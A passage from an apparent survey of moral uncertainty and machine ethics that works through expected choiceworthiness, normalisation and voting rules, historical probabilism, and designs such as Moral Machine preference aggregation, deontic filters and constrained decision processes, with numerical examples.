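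Some philosophers think that neither calculation bears on what anyone ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weatherson, Harman and Hedden hold that what someone ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on how confident the person is in them. Harman argues that ignorance of basic moral principles would otherwise excuse wrongdoing. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that certainty alone excuses nobody, but that a person who has carefully weighed all the moral and factual evidence has done what we can expect of her. Weatherson also sees a regress, since anyone who needs a rule for moral uncertainty may be just as unsure which rule to use. Designers can't wait for the true theory, though, because even a machine that follows one theory and ignores the rest has a rule for moral uncertainty built into it.

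### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend choosing the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*, at least where the theories' scores are comparable. If c(t) is the credence in theory t, and t(x) is the choiceworthiness that t gives to option x, then

EC(x) = c(t₁) × t₁(x) + … + c(tₙ) × tₙ(x).

For the poison this gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−50) = −19.4, and for the deterrent 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2.

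Both results are negative, so a designer who carried over the rule that positive means permissible would leave the machine with no permissible options. If the designer adds 10 to both of the human-only theory's scores, both expected values rise by 6, to −13.4 and 5.8. The deterrent still ranks first, but it now counts as permissible. To get a permissible set from expected choiceworthiness, designers need a zero that means the same thing on every theory.

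The ranking itself requires the theories' scores to share a common unit. If the designers divide the animal-inclusive theory's scores by 50, that theory's own comparisons of the two options stay the same, but the poison now ranks first overall, with 0.2 against −0.592. The ranking reverses when a unit on that theory is worth less than 1/17 of a unit on the other. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares the problem to finding an exchange rate between currencies, and doubts that moral theories provide one. For example, total utilitarianism counts the sum of well-being, while average utilitarianism counts the amount per person. Treating one unit of average well-being as equal to one unit of the total would make average utilitarianism count for almost nothing in most choices.

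Theories that share a value are easier to compare. If both of the designers' theories give equal weight to a given loss to a human being, that loss can serve as the unit, and the −50 then measures how bad the poisoning is relative to it. The encyclopedia notes that this approach has limited use, because utilitarian and Kantian theories have no obvious value in common. Others suppose that there is a single scale of choiceworthiness on which every theory places every action. Kantian ethics also fits this approach poorly, since it classifies acts by whether they violate the moral law, not by how many times worse one is than another.

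Even with a common unit, a theory that the designers hardly believe can determine the outcome. Here the animal-inclusive theory does so whenever its credence exceeds 2/53, or about 3.8%. If its score for the poison were −5,000, a credence of about 0.04% would be enough. The encyclopedia uses the term *fanaticism* for giving this much weight to tiny probabilities of extreme stakes. Designers could ignore very small credences or cap the scores, but both remedies have the same drawbacks here as they did for risky prohibitions.

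Such influence can be appropriate. If there is a 4% chance that using the poison is a serious wrong, it seems reasonable to pay somewhat more for the deterrent. The worry is that a theory can determine the decision merely because its numbers are bigger. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, describes a tension between giving a theory more influence when more is at stake according to it and giving no theory extra influence just because its judgements are more extreme.

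### Giving theories an equal say

Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. In the grain store, the poison then gains 0.6 on one theory and loses 0.4 on the other, so the machine chooses it. With only two options, the result depends only on how each theory ranks them and on the credences, so the machine follows the more credible theory. According to the encyclopedia, the method also weighs the same two theories differently when the available options change. Over several choices, this can leave the agent worse off on every theory it takes seriously.

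Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation over all possible options. This gives every theory's scores the same *variance*, a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 for the human-only theory and 100 for the animal-inclusive one. The poison then gets 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.14 and the deterrent about −0.06, so the deterrent scores higher. The poison would score higher only if the animal-inclusive theory's standard deviation were more than 17 times the human-only theory's.

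This method lets the stakes differ between menus, but someone has to decide how much each possible option counts towards the variance. If designers use the options that the machine has faced, a machine that has worked in slaughterhouses will have seen many options with enormous stakes for animals. The animal-inclusive theory's scores will then have a large spread, and dividing by that spread will make the mice count for less than they would in a machine that had only guarded grain.

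If a theory only ranks the options, there are no gaps to equalise. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill recommends Borda scores for such theories. To score an option, count how many options each theory ranks below it, multiply each count by the credence in that theory, and add the results. With two options, the poison gets 0.6 and the deterrent 0.4. If the machine also carries a second deterrent, which both theories rank just below the first, the poison gets 1.2 and the first deterrent 1.4, so the extra option changes which one scores highest.

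| Option | Human-only theory (0.6) | Animal-inclusive theory (0.4) | Weighted Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| First deterrent | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Second deterrent | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The first deterrent now wins, although neither theory's assessment of it has changed and neither theory favors the second one. Designers could prevent this by making near-duplicates share a single weight, but they would then have to decide which options are near-duplicates.

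Leicht proposes dividing the same total, say 100 points, among the options in the menu under every theory. Points can't be negative, so any theory with negative scores needs its scale shifted first. If both theories' scales are shifted until their worst option is at zero, all 100 points under each theory go to its highest-scoring option, and the poison wins by 60 to 40. If the human-only theory's scale is shifted by one unit more, its scores become 3 and 1, and the poison gets 75 points under that theory and the deterrent 25. The deterrent then wins by 55 to 45. The size of the shift has no moral meaning on a scale without a true zero, so designers would have to fix it by convention.

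### Combining verdicts

Designers can avoid the problem of units by taking from each theory only which options it permits. The simplest rule of this kind, *My Favourite Theory*, permits whatever the most credible theory permits. Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) starts from a different rule, under which the agent chooses an option that is most likely to be permissible. Under either rule the agent chooses the poison, and would still choose it if the animal-inclusive theory gave it −50 million, because neither rule depends on how wrong an act might be.

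*Moral uncertainty and permissibility* (Barry and Tomlin, 2016) gives a case in which this seems clearly mistaken. Ten people are drowning. Sue can kill a bystander to save all ten, mildly harm him to save eight, or leave him alone and let all ten drown. She is evenly divided between a consequentialist theory and a theory that gives great weight to the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Permissible options score 0, and worse wrongs have lower scores.

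| Sue's option | Consequentialist theory | Doing/allowing theory | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, save ten | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Harm one, save eight | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Do nothing | −20 | 0 | −10 |

Barry and Tomlin hold that Sue ought to harm the bystander, even though both theories forbid it. Harming the bystander has zero probability of being permissible, and no rule that follows a single theory can select it. A machine that removed every option no theory permits before comparing scores would also remove it. Lockhart later replaced the probability of being permissible with the expected degree of rightness.

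My Favourite Theory also depends on what counts as one theory. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Tracy is 98% sure of *prioritarianism*, on which benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so her credence is split among 98 versions at 1% each. The remaining 2% goes to utilitarianism, which makes it her favourite. Under My Favourite Theory, she has to do what utilitarianism recommends even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism agree that doing so is wrong.

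Gustafsson, who once defended the rule, replies that if those versions obviously belong together, there must be a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and the rule can use it. If the objection is instead that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on Lockhart's starting principle, which can itself lead to cycles. If three equally credible theories rank x, y and z in the three orders of the majority cycle, the principle would require choosing x over y, y over z and z over x.

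Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory for another reason. Suppose an agent is evenly divided between two theories and will soon read a new argument that raises its credence in one of them to 0.6, but it doesn't know which one. It will then have to choose between a bold and a cautious action, whose values depend on which theory the argument supported.

| | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
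| Argument supports theory 1: bold | 5 | 1 |
| Argument supports theory 1: cautious | 4 | 4 |
| Argument supports theory 2: bold | 1 | 5 |
| Argument supports theory 2: cautious | 4 | 4 |

The theory that gains support always gives the bold action a score of 5 and the cautious action a score of 4, so an agent that follows its favourite theory always acts boldly. If theory 1 is correct, the argument has a 0.6 chance of supporting it, so always acting boldly has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always acting cautiously has a value of 4. The same figures hold if theory 2 is correct. The agent therefore knows in advance that following its favourite theory has a lower expected value than always acting cautiously, whichever theory is true.

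This objection doesn't depend on comparing one theory's units with another's, so a defender can't dismiss it by calling such comparisons meaningless. Gustafsson argues that it also applies to maximising the probability of being right, to the Borda rule and to variance normalisation. He concedes that it may seem strange for the available options to depend on what the argument supports, but says that a more complicated case avoids this. A rule can look sensible in every single choice and still be a bad policy, so designers who expect to revise a machine's credences should compare whole policies on each theory before releasing the machine.

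### How much support does an opinion need?

Catholic theologians argued about verdict-based rules long before anyone assigned numbers to moral theories. They asked when a person may do something if they are unsure whether a law forbids it. In 1577 the Dominican theologian Bartolomé de Medina answered that one may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. An opinion counted as "probable" if its arguments or its supporters could persuade many prudent people, so an opinion and its opposite could both be probable. Medina's view became known as *probabilism*, and rival schools required either more or less support before a person could follow an opinion.

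| Doctrine | One may act on the permissive opinion if it is |
|---|---|
| Laxism | Slightly probable |
| Probabilism | Solidly probable, even if the strict opinion is more so |
| Equiprobabilism | About as probable as the strict opinion |
| Probabiliorism | More probable than the strict opinion |
| Rigorism | Certain, or nearly so |

In the seventeenth century, the dispute divided Jesuits, many of whom were probabilists, from Jansenists, who belonged to a strict Catholic movement. According to the encyclopedia, Jansenists would avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism in his *Provincial Letters* as an invitation to moral laxity. The Church eventually condemned both laxism and absolute rigorism, which left the three doctrines between them.

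In terms of credences, each doctrine is roughly a threshold rule that permits every option likely enough to be permissible. Lockhart's starting principle instead picks the option most likely to be permissible. In the grain store case, a threshold just above 0.5 permits only the poison, a threshold of 0.3 permits both options, and the rigorist threshold permits neither.

None of these thresholds depends on how serious the possible wrong is, but the probabilists made exceptions that served a similar purpose. They didn't allow people to act on a merely probable opinion when another person's established rights or the validity of a sacrament was at stake. Around 1900 a few theologians went further and proposed *compensationism*, which required a greater benefit to justify an act when the law that might forbid it was more important or the opinion permitting it was weaker. This is close to weighing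 expected values, and it won little support.

Probabilists also had a rule against inconsistency. If it was unclear whether Friday had ended, a priest could not both eat meat on the grounds that it might already be Saturday and postpone his Friday prayers on the grounds that it might still be Friday. My Favourite Theory needs a similar rule when two theories tie. *Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of John, who is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either view, he is permitted to try to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version of the rule prevents this by ruling out the tied theory that he has violated more recently.

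### Best and permissible under uncertainty

Barry and Tomlin distinguish what would be morally best for Sue to do, given her uncertainty, from what she may do. Maximising consequentialists give the same answer to both questions, but many theories hold that people may do less than the best. A method that merges the questions therefore assumes that people must do what is best, which is part of the dispute it was meant to leave open. Barry and Tomlin note that Lockhart discusses what is right and what is best together because he rejects the idea of acts beyond duty.

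They argue that if the question is only what is permissible, only the probability and seriousness of wrongdoing should count, not how far above the line of permissibility an option might be. In the grain store, the two scores of +1 become 0, and the expected wrongness is 0.4 × 50 = 20 for the poison and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the deterrent. A rule that permits only the options with the least expected wrongness therefore permits only the deterrent. This rule permits at least one option without needing a cut-off on the expected value.

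However, Barry and Tomlin also reject this rule, because it can be absurdly demanding. Suppose Sue receives $30,000. She is 99% sure that she may keep it or give it away as she likes, and 1% sure that she must give all of it to the poor. Giving everything away is the only option that is permissible on both theories, so its expected wrongness is zero and the rule requires it. A theory with a credence of 1% therefore decides what Sue must do, even though keeping the money would be only a minor wrong on that theory.

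Lockhart answers that giving the money away will be wrong according to the rival theories, since people have duties to themselves and their families. Barry and Tomlin reply that many people don't believe in a duty to keep one's money, and that most theories with such duties would still let a comfortable person give away nearly all of an unexpected $30,000. In another, harsher case of theirs, two theories disagree about which of two hospital visits is a minor wrong, and the only option that both permit is suicide. The rule would require it, although both theories permit suicide precisely on the grounds that the choice should be the person's own.

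They think the problem arises because a theory may evaluate the whole set of permitted options as well as each option in it. Under the theory that lets Sue keep her money, there is nothing wrong with her giving it all away, but there is something wrong with requiring her to. They therefore propose scoring every set of options that could be permitted, including sets that are not correct according to any of the theories. For each theory, the designers average the scores of the options in the set, add a score for the set as a whole, and multiply the total by the credence in the theory. They then add up the results across theories and permit every option in the set with the highest sum.

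In one example, a restrictive theory with a credence of 0.4 permits only X, and gives Y a score of −1 and Z a score of −20. Under this theory, it doesn't matter morally how many options the agent has. A permissive theory with a credence of 0.6 permits all three options, and under it a set of options is objectionable if it leaves the agent too little choice.

| Permissible set | Restrictive theory: average of options | Permissive theory: objection to the set | Overall |
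|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| X, Y | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| X, Y, Z | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

The set containing X and Y is selected, so the agent may do either, although neither theory permits exactly these two options. Barry and Tomlin expect a similar compromise for Sue's $30,000, under which she may keep much of the money but not all of it.

Each theory's score for a set is an average because the agent will perform only one of the permitted options. A sum would treat a thousand minor wrongs at −1 each as equal to a single wrong at −1,000. But in an average, harmless options can offset a terrible one. Suppose the menu gains 18 more options that both theories permit. The restrictive theory's average for the full set rises from −7 to −1, and the set's overall score rises to −0.4. If the permissive theory still deducts 2 points for leaving out only Z, the set without Z scores about −1.2.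 The agent may now do Z, a grave wrong on a theory with a credence of 0.4, because the menu contains more harmless alternatives. Using the lowest score in the set instead of the average would avoid this. On the original three options, it still selects the set of X and Y, which scores −1.6, while the alternatives score −6 and −8.

Ties cause another difficulty, which Barry and Tomlin leave open. Suppose that two equally credible theories both permit D, but one permits E and gives F −4, while the other permits F and gives E −4. If each theory objects equally to the sets {D, E}, {D, F} and {D, E, F}, the first two tie and the third scores lower. Telling the agent to choose between the tied sets lets it do D, E or F, which is the same as permitting the lower-scoring set. Barry and Tomlin suggest that the agent pick one set and stick to it. A machine could do that reliably, although for a single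 decision the result is still the same as permitting all three.

The proposal also requires more kinds of comparison than expected choiceworthiness does. Designers must compare wrongs across theories, compare objections to sets across theories, and then compare wrongs with objections. Barry and Tomlin say they don't know whether these comparisons are possible. Their criticism of the other rules doesn't depend on the answer, since it shows only that a list of permitted options leaves out something that matters according to some theories.

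### Machines that poll moral theories

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman brought these ideas into machine learning with *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They trained agents in small simulations of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward another person. The agents chose actions by a vote among moral theories, in which more credible theories had more influence. Later work has looked more closely at how such votes can go wrong. Szabo, Criado, Such and Modgil asked in 2024 which methods prevent a theory with low credence from having an outsized effect. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* examines Borda voting for AI systems in societies with many conflicting values.

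In this setting, a credence often stands for the share of a population that supports a theory. If a high-stakes theory with 1% credence dominates the decision, one person in a hundred may therefore be overruling the other ninety-nine.

Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that these shares should also change with the circumstances. People usually express their moral preferences about simplified scenarios, where the consequences of each action are known. A real machine may have little time or computing power to predict consequences, which is a reason to rely less on theories that need such predictions. The effect can differ between actions, so each action gets its own set of credences.

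In one example, FROBO, a small firefighting robot, is in a burning hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either a stock of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Both theories under consideration rank the left room higher. Under *act utilitarianism*, which judges each act by its consequences, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0. Under *two-level utilitarianism*, an agent follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't. The right room scores 3 because there is a rule to save lives, and the left room scores 4 because FROBO calculates that the blockade will last and many diabetics will need the insulin.

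The initial credences are 0.6 and 0.4. FROBO's computing power is very limited, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence by 0.1 wherever a score comes from a calculation and leave it unchanged for the one score that comes from a rule. They then rescale each action's credences to add up to 1.

| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: score | 1 | 0 |
| Act utilitarianism: adjusted credence | 0.6 | 0.13 |
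| Two-level utilitarianism: score | 4 | 3 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: adjusted credence | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | 2.61 |

FROBO goes to the right room, although both theories rank that action lower. This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires the combined ranking to place one action above another whenever every theory does.

Szabo and Modgil prove that the violation extends beyond this example. A method violates weak Pareto in some cases whenever it and the way of adjusting credences meet two conditions. First, if some theory scores action a higher than some theory, possibly a different one, scores action b, then some action-specific credences make the method rank a above b. Second, the way of adjusting credences can produce every possible set of action-specific credences in some context. Expected choiceworthiness meets the first condition. Multiplying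 credences by contextual factors meets the second, and so does taking the minimum of the credence and the factors.

Szabo and Modgil explain the result as a form of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. The classic case is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Women had higher admission rates than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the theory that gives low scores has most of the weight for the left room, and the theory that gives high scores has most of it for the right room. They conclude that the violation is not a real problem, and that contextual methods may need standards other than weak Pareto.

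The analogy explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. At Berkeley, the overall rate would have misled someone who wanted to know whether departments favoured men, and they should have looked at each department. By that reasoning, FROBO should trust the comparison within each theory, and the left room scores higher in both. The adjusted credences also make the result depend on each theory's zero point. If we add 10 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, the left room wins by 8.2 to about 3.9. With ordinary credences, adding the same number to all of a theory's scores can't change the ranking.

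Limited computing power gives FROBO a reason to doubt its factual prediction about the blockade, but not to think that act utilitarianism is less likely to be true of one room than of the other. Designers can account for this doubt by lowering the unreliable scores and leaving the credences unchanged. If they halve both scores for the left room, to 0.5 and 2, its expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, against 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the right room. FROBO still saves the patient, but this choice no longer goes against every theory, because two-level utilitarianism now supports it.

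## How do existing machine systems combine filters and scores?

Some systems rank their options by a learned score. Others remove some options first, maximise a task score under a moral limit, or compare options through arguments. Most of these systems need both a filter and a score, though not always where their designers first put them.

### Ranking by averaged preferences

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that chooses whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two possible accidents they prefer. In all, 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 comparisons, about 14 each.

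The system describes each outcome x by 23 numbers, such as how many elderly women are among the victims and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. For each voter it learns a list of weights, β, and the voter's score for x is the weighted sum β·x. People answer inconsistently, so the model adds random noise to the scores. A voter chooses x over z with probability Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The designers average the weights of all voters in advance, because a car can't poll 1.3 million models in a split second. In an emergency, the car chooses the outcome that scores highest on the averaged weights.

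Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once there is a single model of this kind, the outcome with the highest score is a winner under all the common voting rules, so designers don't have to agree on a rule. The choices are also consistent across menus, because each one maximizes fixed scores. But the proof starts from the averaged model, and averaging can overrule a majority, as it did with the clinic's judges.

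Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count over sampled voters 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but the individual models may still be inaccurate. In simulations with 20 artificial voters, models trained on 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, and the real voters supplied only half as many comparisons. Models improve with more data, and in a related project on distributing donated food, where many participants answered up to 100 questions, they correctly predicted about 90% of participants' comparisons.

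Noothigattu and colleagues' system has no permissibility classes, and its scores couldn't supply them. They leave a constant term out of the model because only the order of the scores matters to them. Adding 100 to every score would fit the data equally well, so the scores have no meaningful zero that a designer could use as a cut-off. The data also don't show whether people find either accident acceptable, only which of the two they consider less terrible.

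However, they intend the car to use the score only when it has no technical way to avoid the accident and legal constraints don't settle what to do. The design therefore applies a filter before the score, but they built only the score. They call adding ethical and legal principles the most important next step, and point out that the principles needn't cover every case, because the car can fall back on the vote.

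Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging voters' weights gives a minority less than its share of disputed cases, and that the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. For example, suppose 30% of voters have one weight vector and 70% another, the vectors have equal magnitude, and the dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions. If the vectors are at right angles, their weighted average lies about 23° from the majority's vector, and the minority wins 23/90 of the disputes, or about 26%. If the vectors are 150° apart, the minority wins about 13%.

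Voters may also exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues find that when both groups report strategically, a stable pair of reports may not exist, and when one does, the majority wins every dispute. They discuss taking medians or following a randomly chosen voter as alternatives. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead keeps the individual models and lets them vote. In its tests on Moral Machine data, the averaged model performed much like approval voting, which suggests a bias towards majority opinions.

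Researchers still use these data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), for example, treats 137 countries as voters and uses a model of each to judge 10,000 artificial dilemmas, in which every feature is a random number between −1 and 1. It excludes a country if its model predicts fewer than 50% of the answers it was trained on, which is about the accuracy of random guessing. Such a test can compare voting methods, but it is weak evidence about what the countries' inhabitants think.

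*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) studied how people would allocate kidneys and found that participants decided in different ways that the preference models didn't capture. It concludes that aggregated preferences can't represent a population if the individual models are wrong. A better voting rule won't correct errors in those models. The study also found that discussing decisions with people reveals things about their reasoning that surveys often miss.

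### Filtering first

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) applies the filter before the score. Their example is a care robot in a hospital with three patients. When a patient calls, the robot can answer or recharge its battery.

Baum and colleagues first consider a robot that only maximises expected utility. It is with a patient who needs resuscitation, and it has enough power to help but not to get back to the charging station afterwards. Leaving to recharge would give it a 70% chance of saving two other patients later, which is 1.4 lives in expectation instead of 1, so it would leave. Baum and colleagues think it should stay, because people who saw it turn away from a dying patient would never trust it, and people want guarantees about its behaviour in advance. This argument itself appeals to consequences, and Baum and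 colleagues accept that a full moral agent could include the loss of trust in its calculations. But the robot is not such an agent, and they add that common sense isn't consequentialist anyway.

In one system, a robot uses a *deontic filter* containing ranked principles. Each principle has a condition under which it applies and a set of options that it then permits. The filter finds the highest-ranked principles that apply and permits only the options that all of them permit. The robot then chooses the permitted option with the highest expected utility, breaking ties at random.

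| Situation | The filter permits |
|---|---|
| The call is urgent | Answering |
| The call is not urgent, and the robot lacks the power to deal with it and get back | Recharging |
| Anything else | Both |

If two principles of the same rank permit different options, there may be no option that both permit. Baum and colleagues say that designers who want a robot that never stops operating should choose principles for which this can't happen. They also mention permitting every option that at least one of the highest-ranked principles permits. The robot would then always have an option, but it might be allowed to break one of those principles.

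The filter also ignores every principle below the highest rank that applies. Suppose the top principle permits A and B, and a lower one permits B and C. Only B satisfies both, but the filter still permits A, and the robot will choose A if A saves power. Designers could avoid this by applying the lower principle to the options the top principle permits, whenever that leaves at least one option.

A harder problem is that the robot doesn't know how urgent a call is. Patients can't tell it, because they would be tempted to claim the highest priority every time, so it has only probabilities. Baum and colleagues therefore don't have the robot filter first and then score when information is incomplete. For each situation it might be in, and each principle that applies there, the robot constructs an argument. It weighs the arguments by the probability of the situation and the importance of the principle.

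Suppose there is a 10% chance that a call is urgent and a 90% chance that the robot should recharge. If the robot multiplies probability by importance, and the principle about recharging has an importance of 1, it answers only if the principle about urgent calls has an importance above 9. This turns the principle about urgent calls from a filter into a score. Designers can make the principle absolute again by giving it infinite importance, but then even the slightest chance of an emergency obliges the robot to answer. Absolute prohibitions face the same difficulty under risk.

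The arguments also explain the robot's decision. A relative who wants to know why it didn't come can see which situations it considered, how likely it rated each one, and which principle prevailed.

### Choosing by retrospective argument

A machine can also use arguments to make the choice itself. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turns a procedure by Sven Ove Hansson into an algorithm. For each possible outcome of a choice, the machine checks whether the choice would be a mistake in hindsight, given the information available when it was made. For example, suppose you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. You can defend tossing the coin even if you lose, but you can't defend taking the apple, because you passed up a good chance of something far better.

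Formally, an outcome of option x *attacks* an outcome of option y, according to some moral theory, if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome of y was worse than the outcome of x on that theory.
2. The theory already favoured x over y in expectation when the machine made the choice.

An option's acceptability is the probability that it leads to an outcome that nothing attacks. The machine takes the option with the highest acceptability.

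Kolker and colleagues test this on a library system whose data show that all the other students on a course borrowed the same book. A student who starts revising the night before a test has a 30% chance of passing without a recommendation. If the system recommends the book, the student has a 60% chance of using it and a 70% chance of passing if they do, so their overall chance of passing rises to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. But recommending the book misuses the other students' data.

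| What counts morally | Acceptability of recommending | Acceptability of not recommending | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the student passes | 1 | 0.3 | Recommend |
| The same, plus a ban on misusing data | 0 | 0.3 | Don't recommend |

In the first row, failing to recommend the book is indefensible if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. That is still true in the second row, but every outcome of recommending the book now involves a violation that the machine could have avoided.

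With a single numerical theory, this procedure gives the same result as maximising expected utility. The second condition prevents any attack on the option with the highest expectation. Any option with a lower expectation has at least one outcome worse than the best outcome of the leading option, so it is always attacked. The arguments affect the choice only when theories conflict.

When they do, the procedure's result depends on the probability of a justified complaint, not its seriousness. If the student needed the book to survive an operation and the probabilities stayed the same, the ban would still have the higher acceptability, 0.3 to 0. But if recommending the book carried only a 60% chance of misusing data, its acceptability would be 0.4 and the machine would recommend it. The highest risk of a violation at which the machine would still recommend the book therefore depends on how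 likely the student is to fail without help, not on how bad the violation is.

### The lost insulin

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from single choices to plans. In its main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house. A delivery will arrive in two hours, and in each hour without insulin he has a 0.6 chance of dying.

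| Plan | Both live | Only Hal dies | Only Carla dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal at once | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Wait two hours | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has −8.4. A utilitarian theory therefore favours stealing, while an absolute rule against theft favours waiting. If designers rank one theory above the other, the higher one blocks attacks from the lower. If they rank the two equally, the planner minimises *non-acceptability*, the sum over the theories of the probability that the outcome is open to attack.

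When stealing and waiting are the only plans considered, the utilitarian theory alone gives stealing a non-acceptability of 0 and waiting 0.84, so Hal steals. Adding the rule against theft at equal rank raises stealing's non-acceptability to 1, so Hal waits and will probably die.

The verdict is less stable than it looks from these figures, because the formula for non-acceptability, as written, counts each attacking outcome separately. Waiting has three possible outcomes, in which Hal survives, dies in the first hour or dies in the second. Each attacks stealing, which therefore scores 3. If the designers describe the two deaths as one outcome, the score falls to 2, although how they divide the outcomes shouldn't affect how wrong theft is.

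Kolker and colleagues ran a larger simulation with different probabilities and with Hal's and Carla's interests as separate theories. When the two theories ranked equally, the planner chose stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the rule against theft raised the non-acceptability to 0.237, but the planner still chose stealing. When they replaced that rule with one that allows theft with compensation, Hal left the larger of two sums of money, and the non-acceptability was 0.147. When Carla's life had priority, Hal had to stay at home.

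One version of the planner also has an ordinary task with costs, and it reverses the usual order by applying the cost limit before the moral comparison. It first discards every plan whose expected cost exceeds a budget. It then chooses the least objectionable of the remaining plans, or the lowest-cost one if several tie. The budget keeps an investment system from bankrupting itself by donating to charity, but it can also exclude a morally excellent plan that costs slightly too much. Designers can check for this by reviewing the discarded plans before they settle on a budget.

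The method also scales poorly. The planner solved the simulation in less than a tenth of a second, but the simulation had only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computing time to grow exponentially and recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Maximising under a moral constraint

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, keeps the task and the ethics in separate modules. They object to putting moral penalties into the task score because small changes to a score can change behaviour unpredictably, and because designers must then convert moral considerations into minutes or money.

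Their framework uses a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions that follow one another. It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each step. A *policy* specifies what to do in every state. If V(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, and ρ(π) is true when π is moral, the machine's problem is to

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π).

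The permissibility classes therefore contain whole policies instead of single acts. This matters because a sequence of harmless steps can lead to a state where only bad actions are left. An "ethical governor" that checks each action just before the machine performs it would detect the problem too late.

Svegliato and colleagues offer three versions of ρ, each named after a moral theory that it greatly simplifies.

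| Named after | A policy is moral if |
|---|---|
| Divine command theory | It has no chance at all of entering a forbidden state |
| Prima facie duties | The expected total penalty for neglected duties stays within a tolerance |
| Virtue ethics | Every action matches what a moral exemplar did in the same state |

A computer can solve decision problems with a veto, a budget or a list of approved actions as linear programs. The unknowns are μ(s, a), the expected number of times the machine takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The total reward and the total penalty are weighted sums of these unknowns. The veto sets μ(s, a) to zero wherever action a could lead to a forbidden state.

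Svegliato and colleagues simulated a car driving through a city where each road had a 0.2 probability of heavy pedestrian traffic. They measured the *price of morality*, the value the car loses on its task by following the rule, as a percentage of the value it could achieve without the rule.

| Rule | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
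| Also drive slowly in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Penalty budget of 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Penalty budget of 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Also avoid highways and crowded places, as exemplars do | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The second and fifth rows are identical, although one supposedly represents divine command theory and the other virtue ethics. Both leave the car the same useful options, so it drives the same way under either. The budget has a more distinctive effect. With a budget of 9, the car sometimes uses it up by speeding on the first road when few pedestrians are about, then drives carefully after that.

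Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program a car in two ways. The car was to commit at most one lesser driving offence in expectation and never speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. When the experts defined a penalty budget, every resulting policy was optimal and met the requirements. When they adjusted the reward, most policies were too slow or broke the rules, and the work took an average of 45 minutes instead of 24. The sample was small, and the main requirement was already a limit on an expected number, which is what a budget expresses. The study shows that a constraint is easier to program than a reward when the requirement is itself a constraint.

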